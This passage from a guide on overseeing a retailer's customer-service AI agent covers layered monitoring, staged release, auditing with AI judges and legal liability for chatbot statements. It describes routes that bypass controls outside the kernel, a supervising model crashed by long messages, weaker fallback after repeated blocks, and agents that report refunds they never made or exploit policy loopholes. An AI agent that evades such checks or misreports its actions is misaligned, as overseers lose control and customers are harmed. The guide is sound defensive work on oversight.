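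They then ran 15 scripted actions and compared each control's records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core software through which every program opens files and uses the network. One arrangement had two layers, the agent software's permission system and a gateway in front of its outside tools. The two layers between them checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened direct network connections, took effect unchecked.

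From their wider analysis, Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 routes bypass every control outside the kernel. Adding more controls outside the kernel gives a company more detail about the actions it already checks, but doesn't cover those five routes.

In the test, a control in the kernel checked seven of the eight actions that the two layers had missed, but none of the tool calls. On these counts, all three controls together would have missed only one action, though the researchers didn't test that combination. A kernel control also receives little information about what an action means, so it can record that a program opened a payment file, but not that a refund was for the wrong customer.

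Blocking a route can be simpler than checking each use of it. When the researchers configured the network to refuse direct connections, the agent's two attempts failed without any control having to evaluate them. The retailer could similarly block its agent from scheduling jobs, so it couldn't leave behind a script that pays refunds at midnight.

The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 routes, and the conclusions about the other 11 come from analysing the designs. "Checked" means only that an action passed through a control, which could still have made the wrong decision.

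### Ordering the checks

If every check can block an action and none can release a blocked one, the order of the checks doesn't change which actions get through, as long as the checks don't affect one another. The order does change the cost of running them, because each check receives only the actions that earlier ones have passed. If a later check can release an action that an earlier one blocked, the order also affects safety.

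- Remove unnecessary tools and close unused routes before adding any checks. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.
- Run the fixed rules next, since they take milliseconds and give the same answer every time. Neither the supervising model nor a reviewer should be able to release an action that a "never" rule has refused. If the rule is wrong, its owner can change it.
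- Have the supervising model judge what remains. Its flags should block outright where a mistake would be severe. Elsewhere a reviewer may release an action, ideally after finding a fact that the model lacked, such as a warehouse scan.
- Send the most serious actions to a person even if the model approves them. For these few, either one can block, and the model's approval should not appear on the reviewer's screen until the reviewer has decided.
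- Measure each check on the actions that earlier checks let through. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the model had missed, so the overall figure would exaggerate what they add as a second layer.

Hiding the model's approval is a precaution against reviewers simply copying it, and none of these studies tested whether it helps.

### When a check is unavailable

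An action should stay blocked when the supervising model crashes or takes too long, just as it should when the proxy fails. Otherwise a customer could bypass the supervising model by sending a message long enough to make it fail.

Requiring two sources out of three also helps during an outage. If the warehouse system is down, the photograph and the delivery report can still support a refund, but if two sources are unavailable, the refund has to wait.

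Staff can't simply take over the supervising model's checks, because the retailer's agent takes about 417 actions an hour, more than twice what its reviewers can handle in a day. The retailer should decide in advance which actions may continue under tighter fixed limits if the model is unavailable. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| What has failed | What continues | What waits |
|---|---|---|
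| Supervising model | Order lookups, draft emails, and refunds up to £15 until they total £300 | Other refunds and all outgoing emails |
| Price or warehouse records | Answers that don't depend on them | Refunds that need the missing fact |
| Log of actions | Order lookups | Anything that spends, sends or changes something |
| Proxy | General answers from the published policy | Every tool call |
| Reviewers | Actions that don't need approval | Requests for approval |

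The retailer could lose at most £300 in refunds while the supervising model is down, because the proxy still enforces the limit on the total. If the log fails, spending has to stop even if every other check works, since nobody could later find out what the agent did.

Repeated blocks need a similar plan. Claude Code responds to them by falling back on manual approval, so an agent that keeps trying can end up facing a weaker check. The retailer's proxy should instead suspend the refund tool for that conversation and hand the case to an employee to handle without the agent.

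The model running a check can also change without the check failing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of his test models, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. The retailer should log that field for every check and have someone investigate any change, because it measured its miss rate with a particular model.

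A check may appear to be running while enforcing nothing. Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues' software attempts an action that the control must refuse, and the test starts only once the control has refused it and recorded the refusal. The retailer could do the same every hour by attempting a £10,000 refund on a dummy order that isn't connected to a real account. If the refund goes through, the proxy should shut off the refund tool until someone has found out why.

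## Testing the controls and auditing the records

Attempting a £10,000 refund every hour confirms that the proxy enforces one rule, but it doesn't show how often the agent misleads a customer or refunds the wrong order. The retailer can test for these failures before release, though Mitchell and colleagues point out that tests can't cover everything, because nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might choose. The retailer therefore has to release the agent gradually and keep auditing what it does.

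### Building the test cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures. The retailer can find these failures in complaints, disputed refunds and conversations that staff had to take over. It should add a random sample of ordinary conversations, so that an agent can't pass by refusing every request.

An ambiguous request can make a good test case if the right response is clear. If a customer who has bought two kettles writes "refund my kettle", the agent should ask which one. Such a case can still meet Anthropic's standard, which is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, similarly treats verifying, holding and escalating as valid actions when the evidence is poor.

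Each test case needs a set of starting records, the customer's messages and the correct end result. After the agent finishes, software checks whether the payment system contains the right refund on the right order, since an agent can report a refund it never made. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid solutions that the designers didn't expect.

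Anthropic also suggests giving partial credit, for example when an agent verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Partial credit makes sense for measuring usefulness, but not safety. In Misra and colleagues' framework, a proposed action that fails any safety check gets no overall score, so good work elsewhere can't compensate. A refund to the wrong account should likewise count as a failure, even if the agent was quick and courteous.

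An agent may pass a case once and fail it the next time, so the retailer should run each case several times. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

Someone should also read the records of failed cases, because the test may be at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading software rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave the agent more freedom. The same model failed an airline test because it used a loophole in the booking policy, though Anthropic considered the result better for the user. A retailer might not want its agent to find loopholes in the refund policy, so whoever writes the test case has to decide beforehand whether using one counts as a failure.

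### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a check misses a share p of harmful actions. The chance that it misses none of n independent harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n
```

A perfect result on 50 cases supports at most a claim that the miss rate is below 6%. Anthropic's 20 to 50 cases are enough to find large faults early in development, but a claim that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 cases.

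| Claimed miss rate | Harmful cases needed with no misses | Harmful cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | about 30 | about 46 |
| Under 5% | about 60 | about 93 |
| Under 1% | about 300 | about 473 |
| Under 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

If the test finds more misses, the retailer should report an interval around the miss rate. For example, Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on 52 cases, which gives an interval of 9% to 30%. Narrowing that interval to five percentage points either side would take about 220 cases.

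Only harmful cases count towards these numbers. A sample of 10,000 ordinary actions may contain just ten harmful ones, so the retailer can use it to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely but can learn almost nothing about the miss rate. The table also applies only if the cases differ from one another. If the retailer rewords ten frauds 30 times each, it has 300 cases but much less evidence than 300 different frauds would provide.

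### Releasing the agent in stages

After the agent passes these tests on invented accounts, it can run in shadow mode, as Pal and colleagues' check did at Uber. The agent only drafts replies and tool calls for live conversations, and staff still answer the customers. This tests the agent on real requests at no risk to anyone, but only one step at a time, because customers respond to what the staff wrote rather than to the agent's drafts.

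The retailer then gives the agent a small, randomly chosen share of conversations and expands its authority in steps. Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority: a system may advise, propose actions for human approval, or act alone within fixed limits. In their framework, a system's authority can be reduced when conditions are abnormal, but not increased just because the model's output states a need for more. The retailer's plan might look like this, with illustrative thresholds.

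| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Use every tool on invented accounts | No forbidden action in 300 harmful cases, and at least 285 of 300 ordinary cases resolved |
| Shadow mode | Draft replies and tool calls | Staff accept at least 970 of 1,000 drafts |
| 2% of conversations | Answer customers, with staff approving every refund | At most 6 of 300 conversations contain a failure |
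| 10% of conversations | Also pay refunds up to £15 | The failure rate in 2,000 conversations is below 4%, even at the top of its interval |
| All conversations | Also pay refunds up to £50 | Monthly audits stay within the same limit |

The retailer should write these conditions before it has any results, since a team that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that 5% is close enough to 4%. It also needs conditions for returning the agent to an earlier stage. For instance, the agent could go back to shadow mode if it discloses one customer's data to another. The agent should repeat the first two stages whenever it gets a new model or tool.

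Checking audit results repeatedly raises the chance of being misled by one of them. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits and recalculated a standard 95% interval after each of 3,000 records. Only 53.5% of the audits had intervals that all contained the true rate. A manager who looks at the figures daily and widens the agent's authority on the first good day will therefore sometimes act on a chance result. The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many conversations to audit. Ameur and colleagues also tested a type of interval that allows for repeated looks. It was wider, but contained the true rate throughout 99.5% of the audits.

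### Testing the reviewers and the stop button

The retailer can test its reviewers by planting requests they should refuse, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The planted requests should resemble real mistakes, such as a refund for a machine the warehouse has already replaced. The proxy marks them so that no money moves if someone approves one. Staff should know that the company plants requests, but not which ones are planted.

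If the retailer planted two bad requests a day among the usual 190, it would have 40 after 20 days. If reviewers refused 30 of them, their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. For one employee who refused 15 of 20, the interval would be 53% to 89%, which is too wide for ranking employees. The test may also overstate the usual catch rate, since planting makes bad requests less rare and reviewers may pay more attention when they expect planted ones.

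Staff should also rehearse shutting the agent down. At a quiet hour, a manager asks the employee on duty to stop the agent and measures the time until its last tool call. If the employee needs 15 minutes to find the right screen and someone with permission to use it, the agent will take about 104 more actions. Afterwards, staff check whether any scheduled emails or pending refunds still went out, and whether customers who were mid-conversation reached a person. They should practise restarting the agent too, because an employee who doesn't know how to restore the service may hesitate to stop it.

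### What the auditor model reads and writes

An auditor model can read far more finished conversations than the staff can, but it needs complete records. Misra and colleagues' format for a proposed action covers the action's details, the evidence cited, the checks performed, the system's authority and whether the action is reversible. The retailer should add the customer's messages, the documents the agent retrieved, the policy version in force, every guardrail's verdict and the payment system's result. Because the agent's own account is unreliable, the proxy should write this log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

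The auditor can read every record at first, then switch to a random sample when there are too many records to read them all affordably. It can also read records that look suspicious, such as those with three refund requests, but the retailer should leave these out when it estimates the failure rate, because including them would make the estimate too high.

The auditor judges each record against a written standard, which is a numbered list of questions such as "Did the agent promise a payment that the policy doesn't allow?" Yes-or-no questions seem to work better than ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn. Where all five agreed, the AI judge scored 0.93 against their answer on a yes-or-no question but only 0.63 on a rating scale. Anthropic recommends asking about each issue separately and letting the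 model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

Ordinary software, rather than an AI judge, should check whatever it can. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave an AI judge full records of agents' work and the source code of the grading rules. The judge still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that the rules caught by matching details of the tool calls, and it sometimes made excuses for the agent. With audit logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

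For each question, the auditor returns a verdict and quotes its evidence:

```
Record: conversation 51873
Standard: version 14, question 3
Verdict: yes, the agent promised a payment the policy doesn't allow
Evidence: agent's second message, "We'll refund £34 to your card by Friday."
Policy: "Refunds on unopened goods: 28 days from delivery"
```

Software can confirm that both quotations appear word for word in the sources. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that the auditor has misunderstood, so people have to check some of the verdicts.

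### Correcting the failure rate

Staff should check a random share of the records that the auditor marked clean, as well as some that it flagged. Otherwise nobody will find the failures it missed. Staff should judge each record before they see the auditor's result, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it first, an effect that Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias.

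Suppose the agent has handled 2,000 conversations at the 10% stage, and the auditor has flagged 120 of them.

| Auditor's verdict | Records | Records staff checked | Failures staff found | Estimated failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Clean | 1,880 | 300 | 3 | about 19 |
| Total | 2,000 | 360 | 23 | about 59 |

Staff checked half of the flagged records, so each failure they found there represents two. Each failure they found among the unflagged records represents about 6.3. The estimated failure rate is 59 in 2,000, or 2.9%. The auditor's figure was 6%, about twice as high, because two-thirds of its flags were false. If staff had checked only the flagged records, they would have estimated 2% and missed about a third of the failures.

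The agent should stay at the 10% stage for now because the 95% interval around the 2.9% estimate runs from roughly 2% to 5%, past the 4% limit. Most of that uncertainty comes from the three failures among the clean records, since a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. If staff checked all 120 flagged records and 900 clean ones and found failures at the same rates, the top of the interval would fall to just under 4%.

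At five minutes a record, the first check takes 30 hours and the larger one takes 85. Five minutes may be too low an estimate. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that reviewers took about 24 to 36 minutes for each customer service conversation, although those reviewers scored twelve measures and traced speech recognition errors. A short standard reduces the time each review takes.

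The retailer may be tempted to check one batch by hand and reuse the auditor's error rates later. In the example, the auditor missed about 32% of failures and flagged about 4.1% of acceptable conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for this purpose, which for failure rates is:

```
failure rate = (share flagged - false-alarm rate) / (1 - miss rate - false-alarm rate)
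```

If the auditor flagged 7% of conversations the next month, the corrected rate would be (0.07 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.32 − 0.041), or about 4.5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the calculation, converting a limit on the true rate into the share that an imperfect judge would flag. At these error rates, a 4% limit converts to about 6.7% of conversations flagged, so the retailer could set an alert at that level.

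The human-labelled sample has to be large enough to give reliable estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 labelled records, and a ten-point interval is far too wide for judging whether a 4% limit has been met. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the labelled sample is small.

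Reusing the error rates also assumes that they haven't changed. Lee and colleagues present their correction as reliable when new records differ from the labelled sample, but this depends on the judge being just as accurate on the new records. When Ameur and colleagues tested cases where it wasn't, applying one correction to four simulated agents produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Random human checks of each agent's records kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. The data were partly synthetic, but uneven judge accuracy is realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of records but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

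An update that makes the retailer's agent take more steps could therefore make the auditor less accurate, even if nobody changes the auditor. Having people review a fresh sample each month costs more than reusing old error rates, but it is much safer.

### How well AI judges agree with people

A high rate of agreement can hide a lot of errors. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an AI judge and a person assessed 855 pairs of responses from agents. In one comparison they agreed on 95.5%, but a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with the person on 90%. The AI judge caught 79 of 83 unsafe cases, but 35 of its 114 alarms were false, so it would have reported an unsafe rate of 13.3% when the person's was 9.7%. In two other comparisons, 39% and 50% of its alarms were false.

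Small disagreements also add up over a long record. In a validation set from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 99.3% of individual criteria but on only 91.7% of whole records. Most of the differences were about interpretation. For example, the judge credited an agent with handling sensitive data safely when the agent had never opened it.

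People don't always agree with one another either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 agent records as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80.0% of them. The AI judge agreed with individual people almost as often, 78.1% of the time. Where both people agreed, it matched them 85.2% of the time, so it still got about one in seven of these clearer cases wrong.

An AI judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with people on 200 cases involving programming agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide from a long log whether it had followed its instructions.

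Singh and colleagues, who work for the customer service software company Sprinklr, found a similar split in 242 retail and telecoms conversations with voice agents. People and the AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave similar average scores for efficiency. For the safety of irreversible actions, people's average scores were 1.2 to 1.8 times as high as the judges' in retail and four to six times as high in telecoms. The judges rated the customer's experience about twice as highly as people did. These averages don't show how often a person and a judge agreed about the same conversation, but they suggest that the retailer should have people audit irreversible actions.

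Older models did badly at finding side effects. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 records of agents using websites. Each of the 12 AI judges tested was wrong about at least 30% of the runs it marked successful. GPT-4o mini, a small model, caught 71% of the runs with side effects, but about 13 in 14 of its alarms were false. Fixed rules were right more often than the AI judges when they marked a run successful, but they recognised only 56% of the successes. Rules therefore seem better suited to detecting a forbidden tool call than to deciding whether a customer got what she needed.

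AI judges can also outperform ordinary reviewers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 customer support cases, using an expert's labels as the correct answers. The judge did better on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. It checked whether summaries were complete and truthful, which is easier than deciding whether an agent had the authority to act.

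Earlier research that Ameur and colleagues cite found that some judges also favour longer answers and their own output, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Human checkers aren't a complete remedy, because people also mistake fluent writing for accuracy, as Mitchell and colleagues note. None of this research measures the bias in audits of customer service agents, so the retailer has to test for it. It can take 100 audited records, have someone polish the agent's wording without changing its actions or promises, and count how many verdicts change.

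Adding more judges may not help, because models often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score from three language models matched another judge's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong.

### What an audit can't undo

An audit can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of one customer's medical history to another. Anthropic describes monitoring of live systems as reactive, because problems reach users before the company knows about them. If a fault affects 1% of the retailer's 2,000 daily conversations, it will affect about 600 customers before a monthly audit reports it. A nightly audit could reduce that to about 20, though a fault that affects only a few conversations may take weeks to appear in a sample.

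Good records help the company fix the mistakes it still can. If an audit finds that the agent applied the draft 60-day returns policy, staff can search the log for every conversation that used that version, contact the customers the agent misled, and honour or correct its promises. They can then add the case to the tests that the next version of the agent must pass before release.

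## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

Suppose an audit finds that the retailer's agent told 40 customers they had 60 days to claim a refund when they had only 28. The retailer must work out what it owes them, and it may want to pass the cost on to its software supplier. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have each held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements, and neither accepted the argument that the chatbot was to blame.

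### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel.

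Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and $845.38 to fly back. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023 a representative of the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

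Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02.

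The Air Canada decision has little force as precedent. It comes from a small claims tribunal, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't bind American courts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a company that submitted its terms might do better. The case isn't clear evidence about language models. PYMNTS says the chatbot fabricated the policy, but Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and an employee could have written the chatbot's answer in advance.

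### The German ruling on a company's own acts

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. Its managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors without a specialist qualification. The company's chatbot told a user that both directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued under German law on misleading business practices.

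Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate texts from Aesthetify's website. The court nevertheless treated the false answers as the company's own acts. It compared the chatbot to an automated contract generator, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to the provider in 2021. It also held the company responsible for its contractor's work.

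After the association complained, Aesthetify instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The judges took these easy changes as proof that the company controlled the chatbot. They said it could have made the same changes before launch, because prospective patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications.

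The retailer should therefore test the questions its customers are most likely to ask before anyone complains. It should also choose a more precise fix than Aesthetify's. The clinic's website had advertised real specialists among its current and former staff, so a filter on the word "specialist" would block true answers as well as false ones.

Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many consumers trust an answer more when it comes from a computer, but it cited no study. It did not decide whether a company is responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions, as the user of the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot did.

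The court banned the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the German and Canadian decisions as possible signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable, regardless of how careful they were. Strict liability fits the German ban better than *Moffatt*, where the airline lost partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care. In a negligence case, the retailer's test results could help its defence.

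Another German court held Google responsible for AI-generated search answers that falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no US decision comparable to *Moffatt*. The closest US cases alleged that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

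### A promise, a misleading answer and a lost request

An agent's mistake can create three different legal problems, and the retailer needs a different control for each.

A promise may bind the company even if nobody authorized the agent to make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on agency law, distinguishes actual authority, which comes from the chatbot's scripts and instructions, from apparent authority, which depends on what the company led a reasonable customer to believe. A customer could reasonably believe a £34 refund offer from an official support agent, but it would be much harder to argue that the Chevrolet chatbot's user reasonably believed its one-dollar offer.

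A misleading statement can cost the company money without becoming part of a contract. Suppose the company accepts returns for 28 days. On day 20, a customer asks how long she has to return her £34 kettle, the agent tells her 60 days, and she sends it back on day 35. If the answer was a binding promise, she can demand her money back. If it was only misleading, she would have to show that she relied on it and lost something, which she couldn't do if she would have missed the 28-day deadline anyway.

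A warning that the agent makes mistakes may not help the retailer much. Mondaq argues that such a warning counts for less if the company puts the chatbot in an official app, gives it access to the customer's account and makes staff hard to reach.

The third problem is that a customer's message may never reach the department that handles disputes, even if everything the agent writes is true. For example, a customer may write "that transfer was not mine" and get only a polite, accurate reply. Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank that receives a qualifying notice of an error in an electronic transfer must begin a set procedure, even if the notice was oral. Regulation Z, which covers credit billing, generally requires a written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A chat message may not meet that requirement, but the lender could still be in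 trouble if its chatbot said it had opened a dispute and the customer then missed the deadline.

If the retailer offers a store card, it should check messages for legal notices before its topic filter runs, because the filter could treat a notice as off-topic and return a stock reply. The software should record when the notice arrived, send it to the right team and tell the customer whether she must also write to another address. Testers should count lost notices separately, because a measure of false statements won't include them.

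### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The retailer couldn't avoid a claim in California by showing that nobody told its agent to email a customer's medical history to a stranger.

The law doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI does. The person suing still has to prove a case, and the company may present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. If a supplier changed the model without telling the retailer, for example, the retailer could argue that the supplier was partly to blame. It would need records showing which model was running and when it changed.

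### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
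- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The Act also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, says the obligations for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices or machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

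A retailer's agent that only answers questions about kettles and pays small refunds is probably not high-risk. If the retailer also uses AI to rank job applicants or assess customers for a store card, Article 14 is likely to apply to those systems. The retailer should therefore check each use separately, even if one supplier provides all the systems.

The automation bias requirement is hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A provider can warn of the bias in its manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how much time they have for each case.

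Awareness may not help much either. In the experiments described earlier, people stopped between 14% and 60% of the actions they should have refused, depending on the task and the way they gave permission. If the store-card system wrongly recommended rejecting 50 applicants a month, reviewers who caught errors at those rates would still reject between 20 and 43 of them. The rates may be different for credit decisions, so the company needs to measure them before it tells a regulator that human review protects applicants.

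### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), states that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

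IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and would let users add their own checkpoints. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action. The framework also divides responsibility within the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults.

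The framework goes further than Article 14 by recommending that companies check whether their reviewers are effective. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, how quickly they respond, and which reviewers decide very differently from the rest.

These figures can suggest a problem but not confirm it. A reviewer who refuses 1% of requests may be approving the rest without reading them, or may be checking an agent that is right 99% of the time. Speed is easier to interpret, since nobody can check a disputed £180 refund in three seconds. The retailer still has to plant bad requests to learn how many mistakes reviewers catch.

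IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs. Hossain and colleagues' results support only part of this advice, since their reviewers approved harmful requests most often when they saw only a short description. A request should therefore be easy to read but still include any fact that would change the decision.

### Whether the law should require a person

Supporters of mandatory human oversight want someone to answer for a decision, a way for the person affected to contest it, and someone to use judgement where the rules don't fit. The DPD customer who couldn't get past the chatbot had nobody to hear his case. A customer whose kettle arrived late because she was in hospital may deserve a refund on day 30, and a sensible employee can give her one.

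Opponents can reply that a reviewer may have responsibility without any real control. An employee might handle 95 requests a day, see one line about each and have a target for closing cases. If she approves a fraudulent refund, the log contains her name but not those of the managers who chose the workload, the screen and the target. The company may appear to have human oversight even though the reviewer's main role is to take the blame for mistakes.

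Accountability seems the weakest of the three reasons for requiring a person to approve each action, because the company can be held accountable without that approval. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it binds a company to contracts that a human agent signs in its name. Air Canada and Aesthetify were both held responsible for their chatbots' answers, even though no employee had approved them.

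Contestability and judgement are better reasons to involve a person, but they often call for review after the decision. A customer who appeals can explain what went wrong, so the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the agent, unlike someone approving routine requests. But an appeal can't undo an email leak, and customers usually won't complain about a refund that was too generous. Those errors need fixed rules or approval in advance.

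A legal requirement for human review would be more useful if it covered results as well as the presence of a reviewer. A company would have to show how many planted errors its reviewers caught, how long they had for each case and whether they could refuse approval without a penalty. If they caught only 14% of the errors, the company couldn't count their approval as a strong safeguard and would have to reduce the agent's powers or improve the review. Complying would cost more, so the rule makes most sense for decisions in areas such as jobs and credit, where a mistake can do serious harm.

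### Insurers and suppliers

Insurers are beginning to ask about oversight too. In AdExchanger's *Programmatic IO*, Betty Louie, general counsel of the marketing technology company The Brandtech Group, calls insurance underwriters "a new player in the AI discussion". She expects them to have their own views on a company's policies, including how active the human in the loop must be. She isn't an insurer and gives no premiums or policy wording, so her comments don't show what cover is available.

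The retailer should ask its insurer whether the policy covers false promises, mistaken payments and data disclosures caused by an agent. It should also ask what "human approval" means in the policy. If cover depends on a person approving every payment above £250, and a manager lets the agent pay up to £500 without approval over Christmas, the insurer may refuse a claim for a £400 refund. The retailer should therefore check the policy whenever it changes the agent's limits.

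A contract with a supplier can divide the cost of failures, but it generally can't remove a customer's claim against the retailer. IMDA advises companies to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to require information about what the agent can do and how it handles data. If the supplier can't provide enough control or logging, the company should consider another product or give the agent less access.

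The retailer could start from who was able to prevent each failure:

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used an expired returns policy that the retailer had uploaded | Retailer | The retailer bears the loss |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | Supplier | Advance notice, time to retest, and compensation if the supplier gives neither |
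| The supplier's system exposed customer data | Supplier | Security duties, prompt notice and compensation |
| A supervising model missed more bad refunds than the supplier had promised | Mostly the supplier | An agreed test, with a price reduction or a right to leave |
| Nobody can reconstruct a payment because the tool's log is missing | Supplier | A duty to keep the log and give the retailer access |

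Compensation clauses often cap what the supplier pays. If a model change leads the agent to promise £34 refunds to 1,500 customers, the refunds cost £51,000. With a cap of £20,000, the retailer pays the other £31,000 even if the supplier admits fault. The retailer may gain more from setting a lower limit on what the agent can promise than from negotiating at length over the cap.

A refund may also depend on several suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them can make an agent reliable alone. The retailer should make sure its contracts don't leave gaps that let suppliers blame each other.

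### Records of who approved what

In *Moffatt*, the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not produce its contract terms or any evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the customer's figure of $380. The retailer needs records good enough to settle such questions, including records that show it was wrong.

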